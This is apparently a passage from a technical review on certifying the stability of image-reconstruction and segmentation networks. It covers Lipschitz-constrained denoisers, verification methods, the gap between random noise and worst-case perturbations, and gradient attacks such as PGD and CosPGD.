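The bound for SMUG becomes so large because it multiplies the worst case of each round by the worst case of the next. The same calculation works for any neural network, with layers in place of rounds. If every layer has a known Lipschitz constant, the product of these constants is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. In exact arithmetic, this bound is certain to hold, and the network has to run only once per prediction.

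### Multiplying the layers

Most layers consist of a linear map followed by an activation function. The commonest activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The constant of a linear map is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, give the product bound for a network with ℓ layers as

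L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_ℓ,

and mention the criticism that it is too pessimistic to be useful.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overestimate the constant of the whole network. For example, in a network with two numbers per layer, one layer might multiply the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave both numbers unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With five such pairs, the product is 10¹⁰ and the true constant is still 1. The product is exact only if every layer stretches most in the direction that the layer before it stretched most. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*.

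Designers can avoid the growth by giving every layer a constant of at most 1, which keeps the product at or below 1 at any depth. They can do this for a convolution by using the Fourier transform, which splits it into one small matrix per spatial frequency. If the image wraps around at its edges, the convolution's constant is the largest factor by which any of these matrices can stretch a vector. Dividing the convolution by this factor brings its constant to 1. Spectral normalisation takes less computation, but it only estimates the factor and can come out too low, so it doesn't guarantee a bound, as Shukla and Nair (2026) point out in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*.

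However, dividing each layer by its exact constant can ruin the network. In the example, dividing by 10 leaves the first layer with factors of 1 and 0.01 and the second with 0.01 and 1, so together they shrink both numbers to a hundredth of their size. Shukla and Nair divided every convolution of DnCNN, a standard denoising network, by its exact constant and trained the result on colour photographs. They measured quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 20·log₁₀(255/e) decibels for a root-mean-square error of e grey levels. For noise with a standard deviation of 15 levels, the network reached 24.84 decibels, compared with 24.61 for the noisy photographs.

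One remedy is to use orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every vector. An activation called GroupSort works well with them because it sorts small groups of numbers, whereas ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The product bound is much closer to the true Lipschitz constant in such a network, since no layer stretches one direction while shrinking another.

### Penalties on training images

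A milder approach is to train an ordinary network with a penalty on its steepness at the training images. In the earlier example of two images with nearly equal measurements, the best function under training noise of σ = 0.02 has a steepness of 625 halfway between the two measurements but below 0.01 at the measurements themselves. A penalty applied only at those two points would miss the steep region between them.

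In *Trainable Nonexpansive Denoisers for Contractive Image Reconstruction* (2026), Sinha, Banerjee and colleagues observed such failures in practice. They tested two reconstruction methods whose denoisers were versions of DRUNet, a strong unconstrained network, trained with penalties of this kind. Both methods had convergence guarantees that applied only if the penalised property held everywhere. Both diverged when used to triple the resolution of a photograph of coral.

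### A denoiser made of wavelet steps

A function is nonexpansive if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and contractive if the constant is below 1. In March 2026, Shukla and Nair presented a denoiser with 30 layers, each designed to be contractive. Let y be the noisy photograph and x the current estimate, which starts as the photograph. Each layer works as follows:

1. Mix the estimate with the photograph: z = (1 − α)x + αy, where training chooses α between 0 and 1.
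2. Split z into wavelet coefficients, pull every fine-detail coefficient towards zero by a learned threshold, and transform back.
3. Apply a convolution with constant 1, and multiply the result by slightly less than 1/(1 − α).

The mixing step multiplies the difference between two estimates by 1 − α. The wavelet step can't enlarge it, because the transform preserves lengths and pulling two numbers towards zero by the same threshold never moves them apart. The final convolution can enlarge the difference, which lets it restore detail, but only by a factor of less than 1/(1 − α), so the whole layer has a Lipschitz constant below 1.

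Shukla and Nair's stated guarantee, that no perturbation of the input grows on its way to the output, does not follow from their proof. The proof compares two estimates but keeps y the same for both, whereas perturbing the photograph also changes y, which enters at every layer. If α is 0.5 throughout, the same steps then allow the output to change by almost 31 times as much as the input, because the perturbation enters once through the starting estimate and once more through each layer. Some weights that meet all the constraints come close to this by adding the photograph to the estimate 30 times. A trained denoiser would not do this, because its pictures would be far too bright.

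They also process large photographs in overlapping patches of 64 × 64 pixels and blend the results. With a new patch every 32 pixels, most pixels lie in four patches. Even if the Lipschitz constant for each patch were 1, the simplest bound on the constant for the blended photograph would be 2.

In tests, the denoiser's output changed much less under gradient-based attacks than the outputs of DnCNN and Restormer, a large unconstrained network. The denoiser also handled mild JPEG compression better than Restormer.

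### A denoiser made of weighted averages

In July 2026, Sinha and colleagues published a different design, in which a neural network computes weights but never produces pixel values. Each output pixel is a weighted average of the 225 pixels within seven rows and seven columns of it. The network, which has 0.9 million parameters, compares a reference image ξ with shifted copies of itself and gives more weight to places that look alike. Once ξ is fixed, the weights are fixed too, so the denoiser is a matrix acting on x.

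A matrix of averages never raises the brightest pixel, but it can still increase the ℓ2 norm. If 100 output pixels all copy the same input pixel, an error of 1 in that pixel becomes an error of length 10. To prevent this, Sinha and colleagues first make the raw weight that pixel i gives to pixel j equal to the weight that j gives to i. The table of raw weights K is then symmetric. Dividing each row by its total would destroy the symmetry, so they divide by square roots on both sides instead:

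S = C^(−1/2) K C^(−1/2),

where the diagonal matrix C holds the row totals of K. The rows of S do not sum to 1. They therefore divide S by its largest row sum and assign the weight still missing from each row to the pixel itself.

The resulting matrix is symmetric, has no negative entries, and has rows that sum to 1. A symmetric matrix stretches vectors by at most the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, which is 1 here because each row computes a weighted average. The Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly 1, whatever the weight-choosing network has learned.

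This guarantee also holds only if the reference ξ, which determines the weights, stays fixed. When the denoiser works on a photograph, ξ comes from that photograph, so a perturbation changes the weights too. Sinha and colleagues measured denoising quality with the plain averages, before the symmetrising step, and those can have a Lipschitz constant above 1.

The table gives PSNR in decibels at three noise levels on CBSD68, a set of 68 colour photographs. The two papers use different unconstrained baselines, so each new denoiser is best compared with the baseline directly below it.

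| Denoiser | σ = 15 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (noisy photographs) | 24.61 | 20.17 | 14.15 |
| DnCNN with normalised convolutions | 24.84 | 22.54 | 19.76 |
| D-DRS, an earlier nonexpansive denoiser | 30.07 | 27.51 | 24.11 |
| Wavelet denoiser, March 2026 | 32.74 | 29.78 | 25.61 |
| Restormer, unconstrained | 33.85 | 30.90 | 26.65 |
| BM3D, a classical method | 31.18 | 28.68 | 25.77 |
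| Averaging denoiser, July 2026 | 33.64 | 31.03 | 27.72 |
| DRUNet, unconstrained | 34.35 | 31.73 | 28.53 |

The wavelet denoiser scores about 1.1 decibels below Restormer, which means about 29 per cent more squared error. It has 365,000 parameters, while Restormer has 26.1 million. The averaging denoiser scores 0.7 to 0.8 decibels below DRUNet. On greyscale photographs of city buildings, the gap between the wavelet denoiser and the unconstrained networks grows to about 2 decibels.

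### From a denoiser to a reconstruction method

A denoiser alone cannot reconstruct an image from incomplete measurements. Plug-and-play methods therefore alternate it, as MoDL does, with a step that moves the picture closer to agreement with the measurements. In Sinha and colleagues' version, the agreement step multiplies differences between two pictures by

E = (I + ρAᵀA)⁻¹,

where ρ sets how strongly the measurements count.

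The matrix E shrinks every difference between two images except those in the kernel of A, which it leaves unchanged. The symmetrised denoiser shrinks every difference except a uniform change in brightness. For deblurring and superresolution, a uniform change is not in the kernel, so every difference shrinks in at least one of the two steps. One round of the method is therefore contractive, with some constant q below 1. Repeating it leads to the same image from any starting point, as Sinha and colleagues illustrate with a blurred photograph of a castle.

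Convergence is a weaker property than robustness to perturbed measurements. If the measurements change by δ, the agreement step adds a difference of at most (√ρ/2)‖δ‖₂ in every round, and each later round multiplies it by at most q. Adding up all rounds gives a bound on the final picture's change:

√ρ‖δ‖₂ / (2(1 − q)).

The theorem proves only that q is below 1. For large pictures, q may be very close to 1, because local averaging hardly affects slow changes in brightness. One example is a 320 × 320 picture that wraps around at its edges, with equal weights for all 225 neighbours, ρ = 1, and a blur that leaves uniform pictures unchanged. The inequality in Sinha and colleagues' proof then gives q ≤ 0.9973, and the bound allows a perturbation to grow about 185-fold.

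This bound requires a fixed ξ, but the method updates ξ for about 20 rounds before freezing it, so ξ depends on the measurements. A full certificate would also have to account for how the perturbation affects ξ during those rounds.

The constraint lowered image quality only modestly in Sinha and colleagues' tests. On ten photographs with nine kinds of blur and the lower of two noise levels, their method averaged 28.29 decibels, compared with 29.09 for the best competitor and 26.26 for a method based on total variation. In Shukla and Nair's tests, the constraint helped. When they doubled the resolution of blurred photographs from CBSD68, the constrained wavelet denoiser reached 25.61 decibels and Restormer 24.51, although Restormer is the better denoiser. A plug-and-play method applies its denoiser many times to pictures unlike those it was trained on, so steadiness matters more than quality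 in a single pass.

*Prompting Lipschitz-constrained network for multiple-in-one sparse-view CT reconstruction* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Lipschitz-constrained network in a similar way for CT scans. One model handles 60, 90, 120 or 180 views, which addresses Antun and colleagues' concern that every sampling pattern might need its own network. However, the paper's definition of a Lipschitz constraint accepts any finite constant, and a proof that a constant exists is a useful certificate only if the constant is small.

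### What classical reconstruction guarantees

Classical methods offer a benchmark for how large such a constant need be. del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser (2022), in *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms*, propose comparing methods through the inequality

‖f₁ − f₂‖ ≤ K‖y₁ − y₂‖₂^β,

where f₁ and f₂ are the reconstructions from measurements y₁ and y₂. With β = 1, K is the Lipschitz constant.

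For Tikhonov regularisation, which minimises ½‖y − Af‖₂² + λ‖f‖₂², they give the constant K explicitly. If A multiplies the length of a pattern by s, the reconstruction multiplies the corresponding part of the measurements by s/(s² + 2λ), and K is the largest of these factors. For λ = 0.01, K cannot exceed 3.54, whatever A is.

This stability makes the reconstruction less accurate. A pattern that A shrinks to a hundredth of its strength would need to be magnified 100 times, but with λ = 0.01 the factor is only 0.50, so the pattern appears in the picture at half a per cent of its true strength. Gottschling and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies to reconstruction in general, and here the user can set it with a single number, λ.

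For ℓ1-minimisation, Lipschitz stability holds if A nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. del Aguila Pla and colleagues add results for penalties of the form ‖f‖ₚᵖ. For 1 < p ≤ 2, the reconstruction is Lipschitz on any bounded set of measurements, with a constant that depends on the set. For p > 2, the exponent β falls to 1/(p − 1). With p = 3, for example, making the perturbation 100 times smaller makes the bound only 10 times smaller.

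### Stable networks that no algorithm can find

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved that training cannot always find a network that is both stable and accurate, even when one exists. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) describes their result as a boundary between the conditions under which deep networks for image reconstruction can be computed and those under which they cannot.

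A sparse-recovery problem shows that a good answer can exist even when an algorithm cannot reliably find it. Minimise |f₁| + |f₂| subject to f₁ + (1 + θ)f₂ = 1. If θ is slightly positive, the solution is close to (0, 1), and if θ is slightly negative, it is exactly (1, 0). For each θ, there is a simple, stable rule for scaling the answer when the measurement on the right-hand side changes. But an algorithm reads only finitely many digits of θ. If they are all zero, it cannot determine the sign of θ, and any answer it gives will be badly wrong for one of the two signs.

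This example is difficult because two unknowns affect the measurement almost identically. Suitable assumptions about A and the images exclude such cases. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen assume sparsity in levels, which limits the number of large wavelet coefficients separately at each scale. Under this and related conditions, an algorithm can compute an accurate and stable network. Their example is FIRENET, whose layers carry out the steps of a classical optimisation method.

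*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a related result for classifiers. For many simple problems, training ReLU networks of a fixed architecture produces inaccurate or unstable networks, even though accurate and stable networks exist for the same problems. Classifiers have to jump between labels, so the theorem does not carry over directly to dense regression. Both results suggest that a stability guarantee has to come from the network's design and the assumptions about the data, because training does not reliably produce a stable network.

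### Fast certificates for segmentation

Segmentation assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. Among dense tasks with fast deterministic certificates, it is the closest to regression. In December 2025, Massena and colleagues built a version of DeepLabV3, a widely used segmentation network, from Lipschitz-constrained layers. For each pixel, the network outputs one continuous score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

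If the network has Lipschitz constant L, an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε changes the full vector of scores by at most Lε in ℓ2 norm. To change the label of a pixel whose two best scores differ by m, the attacker must move that pixel's scores by at least m/√2, which requires a perturbation of size at least R = m/(√2·L). The Lε limit applies to all pixels combined, so an attacker can change a set of labels together only if the sum of the pixels' R² is at most ε².

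The largest number of pixels that could change is the number whose squared R values, added from the smallest up, total at most ε². If every pixel has R = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, at most 100 pixels can change, even in a picture with a million. A certificate that treated each pixel separately would allow all million to change.

The argument applies directly to depth maps and other continuous outputs. At most (Lε/τ)² pixels can change by τ or more, so with L = 1 and ε = 1, at most 100 pixels can change by 0.1 or more.

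On 1024 × 1024 pixel street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, the method guaranteed a pixel accuracy of 81.80 per cent for ε = 0.1 and took about 0.1 seconds per image. Randomized smoothing of an unconstrained network guaranteed 83.13 per cent, with a failure probability of 0.1 per cent, but took 62 seconds per image. For ε = 0.17, smoothing guaranteed 84.84 per cent and the method 77.34 per cent.

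An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is very small for such a picture. Spread evenly over its 3.1 million colour values, it shifts each by about a seventieth of a grey level. Small objects also receive much less protection than the average accuracy suggests. For people, who cover few pixels, the overlap between predicted and true areas was 47 per cent without an attack, but the certificate guaranteed only 3.8 per cent at ε = 0.1.

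The constraint also lowers accuracy. A Lipschitz network trained for accuracy labelled 92.07 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 94.41 per cent for the same design without constraints, and its overlap averaged over classes was 51.80 per cent, compared with 64.55 per cent. Even that network's margins were too small for useful certificates, so Massena and colleagues gave up more accuracy to obtain the guarantees above. On photographs of pets, they compared the certificates with three kinds of attack. The gap between the certificates and the attacks widened as the budget grew, partly because the certificate allows for every output change of length Lε, including many that no input can produce.

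### Following a set of inputs through the network

Formal verification calculates which outputs an existing network can produce for a given set of inputs. The simplest technique, interval bounds, computes a lowest and a highest value for every number in the network. It is fast, but it doesn't track how the numbers depend on one another.

Suppose that two inputs both lie between −1 and 1 and that every layer rotates the pair by 45 degrees. After one layer, each number can reach √2, so the intervals grow by that factor. Each later layer enlarges the previous layer's intervals by the same factor. After 20 layers, the computed intervals run from −1,024 to 1,024, although the true values are back between −1 and 1. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exactly 1.

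Linear bounds avoid this by enclosing each number between two linear functions of the input. They are exact for rotations but lose precision at any ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative. If that input z lies between −1 and 1, the tightest straight line above ReLU is (z + 1)/2, which equals 0.5 at z = 0, where ReLU equals 0. Deeper networks accumulate more of these gaps, and later layers can magnify them. Treating the positive and negative cases separately removes the gaps, but 30 such ReLUs produce about a billion combinations.

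Reachability analysis tracks a whole set of possible inputs through the network. The set is often a zonotope, which consists of all the points obtained by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any coefficient between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. For nonlinear functions, the analysis uses a set that encloses the true set of outputs and may be larger than it.

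Large outputs add to the computation and memory required. For the depth network with 921,600 inputs and 307,200 outputs, a full table of linear lower bounds would have 2.8 × 10¹¹ coefficients and fill about 1.1 terabytes. Combining the separate bounds can also give a loose bound on the whole map. If each output pixel can move by up to 0.01, the combined ℓ2 bound is 5.5, even if no single perturbation can move all the pixels at once.

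According to Massena and colleagues, the running time of these methods usually grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers. They report that researchers have certified individual pixels on images similar to MNIST digits, and that leading verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. DRUNet, for comparison, has 32.6 million.

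### Certified camera positions

Reachability analysis can give strong guarantees when the output has few dimensions and the physics is known. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, February 2026) shows how to certify a camera's position and orientation from one black-and-white image of a known object, such as runway markings. The output is six continuous numbers, three for position and three for angles.

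This method divides all possible camera poses into boxes and computes in advance, for each box, which pixels the markings could occupy. When an image arrives, the method discards every box that could not have produced that image and then tightens the remaining boxes. It does not verify a trained network.

In a simulated landing with images of 200 × 200 pixels, preparation for one set of markings took 1.86 hours and each image took about 2.8 seconds. The certified region averaged 0.16 per cent of the original range of poses and contained the true pose in all 100 trials. It also contained the true pose for all 138 real images of a vehicle sign, each 640 × 480 pixels. The guarantee for real images assumes that the camera detects the object's edges reliably and that noise affects at most 1 per cent of the pixels, a limit that Ladner and colleagues chose from the data.

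This certificate covers correctness as well as stability, because the region must contain the true pose. That is possible because the shape of the object is known exactly and six numbers determine the image up to noise. An MRI scan or a depth map of an unfamiliar room has no such short description.

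## How much worse the worst perturbation is than random noise of the same size

Robustness certificates are still hard to obtain for trained networks and whole images, but it is easy to add random noise to an input and measure the error. Whether this noise test can replace a certificate depends on how much more damage the worst perturbation does than random noise of the same size. For a linear map, a short formula gives the answer.

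### The ratio for a linear map

Any matrix H that acts on n input numbers has n perpendicular input directions that H maps to perpendicular output directions or to zero, scaling each by its own factor. These factors s₁, …, sₙ are the singular values of H, and the largest, s_max, is its Lipschitz constant.

Suppose that every input number receives independent noise with variance ε²/n. The noise then has an average energy (squared length) of ε², and each of the n directions gets an equal share, ε²/n. Since H multiplies the energy in direction i by sᵢ², the average output energy is

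ε²(s₁² + … + sₙ²)/n = ε²‖H‖_F²/n.

Here ‖H‖_F is the Frobenius norm, whose square is also the sum of the squares of all entries of H. The worst perturbation puts its whole energy ε² into the direction with the largest singular value and produces an output energy of ε²s_max². The worst case therefore exceeds the average by a factor of

n·s_max² / ‖H‖_F².

This ratio is 1 if all singular values are equal and n if only one is nonzero. The ratio of lengths, rather than energies, is its square root.

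The table shows how much four linear maps on 256 × 256 greyscale images (n = 65,536) amplify the length of a perturbation. The figure for noise is the square root of the average energy.

| Linear map | Random noise | Worst perturbation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the image unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Projects onto 1,024 dimensions | 0.125 | 1 | 8 |
| One singular value of 100, the rest 1 | 1.07 | 100 | 93 |
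| Returns one number, with s_max = 1 | 0.004 | 1 | 256 |

The projection has 1,024 singular values of 1 and the rest are zero, so the ratio is 65,536/1,024 = 64 in energy and 8 in length. The ratio is large only because the projection removes most of the random noise, and no perturbation grows. The third map is dangerous because it makes the worst perturbation 100 times longer. Its squared Frobenius norm is 10,000 + 65,535 = 75,535, so random noise gains only 15 per cent in energy, or 7 per cent in length. A tester who measured only the average could hardly distinguish this map from the first.

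### Why more noise samples do not help

Drawing more noise is unlikely to find the bad direction, because in n = 65,536 dimensions almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√n = 1/256 in absolute value, and the chance that it is at least t in absolute value is at most 2e^(−nt²/2).

A perturbation needs a cosine of about 0.1 with the bad direction to become ten times longer under the third map. The bound for t = 0.1 limits the chance of this to about 10⁻¹⁴² per random draw, so the chance of seeing it even once in a trillion draws is at most 10⁻¹³⁰. The most damaging of a million draws would typically grow by a factor of about 2.2.

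One gradient step aligns the noise almost exactly with the bad direction. The gradient of ½‖Hw‖₂² with respect to the noise w is HᵀHw, which multiplies each component of w by the square of its singular value. Replacing w with this gradient increases the component along the bad direction from 1/256 to 10,000/256 ≈ 39, while the rest of the noise keeps a length of about 1. The cosine between the noise and the bad direction rises from 0.004 to 0.9997. Repeating the step and rescaling the result each time is the power method, a standard way to compute the largest singular value.

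### From matrices to networks

A network is not linear, but for small perturbations it behaves almost as if it were:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ.

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of all partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at x. Its singular values take the place of those of H. For a 256 × 256 image the matrix would have over four billion entries, but software can multiply a vector by J or its transpose without writing out the matrix. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) applies a generalised power method to the Jacobians of image classifiers to construct single perturbations that fool a classifier on many pictures. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) also supports this local analysis with experiments in which the perturbations that attacks found for trained classifiers pointed largely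 along the directions with the biggest singular values.

Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) computed the singular values of denoising networks directly in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*. They removed all additive constants from DnCNN and other networks, so that the output for a noisy image y is exactly J(y)y, where J(y) is the network's Jacobian at y. For ten natural images of 40 × 40 pixels, most singular values were close to zero, and the networks changed the remaining directions little. Each network therefore acts roughly like a projection onto a few dimensions, which differ from image to image.

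Mohan and colleagues define the effective dimension d as the sum of the squared singular values, ‖J‖_F². They found that d fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ as the noise level σ rose. If the largest singular value is close to 1, as for a projection, the worst case has about n/d times the energy of the average case. With n = 1,600 and d = 100, that factor would be about 16, and doubling the noise level would raise it to about 32. A denoiser that discards more of the noise therefore has a wider gap between its worst and average cases, even if its worst case stays the same.

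This argument holds only near the input where the Jacobian is computed. If the Jacobian changes by at most M per unit of distance, the linear estimate of the output change is off by at most Mε²/2. With s_max = 2 and M = 10, a perturbation budget of 0.01 allows an output change of 0.02, plus or minus 0.0005. At a budget of 0.4, the possible error is as large as the estimate of 0.8. Networks with ReLU activations have no finite M, because their Jacobian is constant within small regions and jumps at the edges. Mohan and colleagues accordingly call their interpretation very local.

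Past the first few edges, the gap can exceed anything in the table. Suppose the output changes by 100·max(0, t − 0.5), where t is the perturbation's component along one particular direction. A perturbation of length 1 in that direction changes the output by 50. Random noise of length 1 has a component of about 0.004 in that direction, which would have to be 128 times as large to pass the 0.5 threshold and affect the output. The Jacobian is zero at the clean image and at practically every noisy copy, so neither a noise test nor the Jacobian's singular values would reveal this sensitivity.

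Test results may not hold even for noise of the same kind if it is stronger. Mohan and colleagues trained an ordinary DnCNN on noise of up to 10 grey levels, and it performed poorly at 90. The network's additive constants appeared to be responsible, because a version without them still worked well.

### What classification had already shown

Researchers first studied the gap in classifiers, which resist a lot of random noise but are fooled by tiny chosen perturbations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the shortest distance from an image to the decision boundary with the distance in a random direction. If the boundary is flat, the distance in a random direction is typically about √n times the shortest distance. As the last row of the table shows, this is because only the difference between the two classes' scores matters near their boundary,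 and that difference is a single number with a single harmful direction.

They also studied mostly random perturbations, where an attacker can search only a random subspace of m dimensions. The attacker then needs a perturbation about √(n/m) times the shortest distance, which is only ten times when m is one per cent of n. On four image classifiers, the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction for subspaces down to that size. The same geometry applies to regression. For the third map in the table, an attacker confined to 655 random dimensions could still find a perturbation that grows about tenfold.

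The proof requires the boundary to be very flat. A ball touching it from either side must have a radius of at least 5n/m times the shortest distance. For a picture with 150,000 colour values and purely random noise, that is 750,000 times the shortest distance. Fawzi and colleagues supported this assumption by plotting two-dimensional slices of the boundary, because its curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

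Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, approached the gap from the other side. If a classifier with a flat boundary gets a fraction μ of noisy copies wrong, where the noise has standard deviation σ, then the nearest error lies at a distance of

−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

from the clean image. For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54. An error rate of 1 per cent then implies an error at distance 0.23, more than 20 times closer. Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors with projected gradient descent and found them at about the predicted distances for most test images. They concluded that adversarial examples are no surprise in classifiers that still make mistakes in noise.

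On this account, noise tests and attacks measure the same underlying weakness. Training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to attacks, and adversarial training reduced errors in noise. Several published defences that only denied attackers a useful gradient did not reduce errors in noise, so a simple noise test would have revealed that they were ineffective.

The link between errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error does not always hold. An adversarially trained network for MNIST digits resisted small perturbations better but did no better in noise, because its decision boundary is far from flat. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1 per cent of noisy copies were classified as a miniature poodle, a rate that predicted an error at distance 0.246. A search for an error with that label found one at 0.189, but a search for an error with any wrong label found one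 at 0.024.

### What carries over to dense regression

The flat-boundary formula works for classifiers because the ratio is known in advance. If the network is nearly linear, the worst perturbation moves a single output number √n times as far as typical noise of the same length, so one can measure how much the output varies under noise and multiply by √n. The same is true of the depth at one pixel. The depth network has 921,600 inputs, so the worst perturbation moves that depth 960 times as far as typical noise does.

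For the whole depth map, the ratio can be anything between 1 and √n, depending on whether the pixels share a harmful direction. One perturbation can cause the largest error in every pixel at once if they all react most strongly to the same pattern, but not if each is most sensitive to a different part of the picture. Measuring the average output error under noise does not distinguish the two cases.

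Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which does not require a flat boundary. If a fraction μ < 1/2 of noisy inputs falls in some set, at least half of all noisy inputs lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of that set. In regression, the set can be all failures, meaning inputs whose output error exceeds the tolerance. If 1 per cent of noisy 256 × 256 images are failures, at least half of the noisy images are within 2.33σ of one. The noise itself has a length of 256σ, so a failure in a noise test is strong evidence that the model is also fragile to much smaller perturbations.

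Finding no failures proves much less. After 10,000 draws without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.03 per cent. If the failures fill everything beyond a flat boundary, a rate that low means the nearest failure is at least 3.4σ from the clean image. But a small isolated region of failures could be arbitrarily close to the clean image, and random noise would still almost never land in it.

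### Damage with non-zero probability

Gottschling and colleagues proved that random noise has a non-zero probability of causing the damage they describe. These results are compatible with that theorem. Under the third map, for instance, the probability of tenfold growth is positive, though below 10⁻¹⁴¹. The theorem guarantees near-certain damage only for noise from a suitable Gaussian distribution with a non-zero mean, and that mean can itself be the harmful perturbation.

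Such noise is plausible. Gottschling and colleagues took perturbations designed against AUTOMAP for one image, used them as the mean of Gaussian noise, and added that noise to the measurements of another image. The reconstruction showed severe artefacts. A badly calibrated scanner could add the same offset to every scan, which a test with zero-mean noise would never include.

Zero-mean noise can also do harm if it is strong enough, and in another of their experiments it made Deep MRI erase a feature of the image. Noise with standard deviation σ has a component of about σ in every direction, including the worst one, so it often causes the same harm once σ is as large as the harmful perturbation. This is why noise caused false reconstructions so often in the earlier example of two images with overlapping measurements. But such noise is √n times as long as the harmful perturbation, so this no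 longer compares perturbations of the same size.

### When a noise test is informative

If a noise test shows an average amplification of a for a linear map with n inputs, the worst amplification lies between a and a√n. For the third map, this range is 1.07 to 275. Narrowing it requires knowledge of the singular values. The worst amplification is close to a if nearly all n singular values are of similar size, but it can be far above a if a few are much larger than the rest.

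Inverse problems with weakened data tend to produce a wide gap between the worst perturbation and random noise of the same size. If a blur reduces one pattern to a hundredth of its strength and leaves the others alone, the matrix that undoes it has one singular value of 100 and the rest 1. Genzel and colleagues measured a wide gap for TV minimisation too, so it is not limited to neural networks. Krainovic and colleagues proved that jittering and robust training are equivalent for a denoiser whose non-zero singular values are all equal, so that no direction inside the subspace is worse than another.

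Nor does removing more noise make a network steadier, as the comparison of Restormer with the wavelet denoiser of Shukla and Nair shows.

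## What it shows when an attack fails

When a noise test leaves a wide range of possible values for the worst amplification, a gradient attack can raise the lower end of that range. An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, so one that does little harm does not show that the network is safe. A guarantee needs an upper bound, which no number of failed attacks can provide.

### Searches that stop too early

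Projected gradient descent (PGD) can get stuck at a low local maximum of the error or run out of steps before reaching a higher one. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) show in *CosPGD* how stopping early can affect a comparison. They attacked two networks that remove blur from photographs, NAFNet and a simpler one called Baseline, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the output quality in decibels under PGD and under their own attack, CosPGD.

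| Attack | Baseline | NAFNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.48 | 32.87 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 10.15 | 10.27 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 8.71 | 8.66 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 7.85 | 5.95 |
| CosPGD, 5 steps | 10.15 | 8.67 |
| CosPGD, 20 steps | 7.85 | 5.81 |

After five steps of PGD, NAFNet looks slightly more robust than Baseline, and after ten the two are level. Between ten and twenty steps, NAFNet's squared error nearly doubles, and it ends up clearly worse than Baseline. Even twenty steps may be too few. An adversarially trained version of Restormer scored 24.5 decibels after five steps, 23.5 after ten and 21.6 after twenty, so its quality was still falling when the test ended.

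An attack can also fail because of a mistake in the code. Agnihotri and colleagues reran a published evaluation of two hardened segmentation networks and found that its attack code treated pixel values between 0 and 255 as if they lay between 0 and 1. After they corrected the scale, ten steps of an ordinary gradient attack reduced the better network's overlap between predicted and true areas from 76 to 27 per cent.

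### Pixels that are already wrong

For an output with many pixels, PGD usually increases the sum of the pixels' losses. That sum can keep growing while most of the output stays correct, because the loss at a pixel that is already wrong has no upper limit. On the segmentation network DeepLabV3, PGD reduced the overlap to about 7 per cent, and going from 40 to 100 steps did not lower it further.

CosPGD multiplies each pixel's loss by a weight before adding up. Let fᵢ be the network's output at pixel i, tᵢ the correct value and ℓᵢ the loss. The attack follows the gradient of

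Σᵢ cos(softmax(fᵢ), softmax(tᵢ)) · ℓᵢ,

where softmax turns a pixel's values into positive shares that add up to 1, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of shares. A pixel that is still right has a weight near 1, and the weight falls as the pixel goes wrong. If the attacker wants a particular false output, tᵢ is that target, the weight becomes one minus the cosine, and the steps reduce the loss instead of increasing it. On DeepLabV3, CosPGD brought the overlap down to nearly zero.

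The main regression test used optical flow, the motion of every pixel between two video frames. Agnihotri and colleagues tried to make RAFT, a widely used flow network, predict no motion in a street scene. After three steps of either PGD or CosPGD, the predicted motion was on average about 20.6 pixels from zero. After 40 steps, the distance was 7.3 pixels with PGD and 4.8 with CosPGD. On an animated film, the distances were 2.8 and 1.6 pixels. PCFA, an earlier attack designed for optical flow, did about as well as CosPGD without using weights like CosPGD's.

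When the attacker only wanted the flow to be wrong, CosPGD and PGD caused the same average error, but PGD produced large errors at a few pixels and CosPGD produced smaller errors at many. Which attack is stronger depends on which output distance is used. The two are equally strong if the tolerance is on the average error, but PGD is stronger if the tolerance is on the largest error at any pixel.

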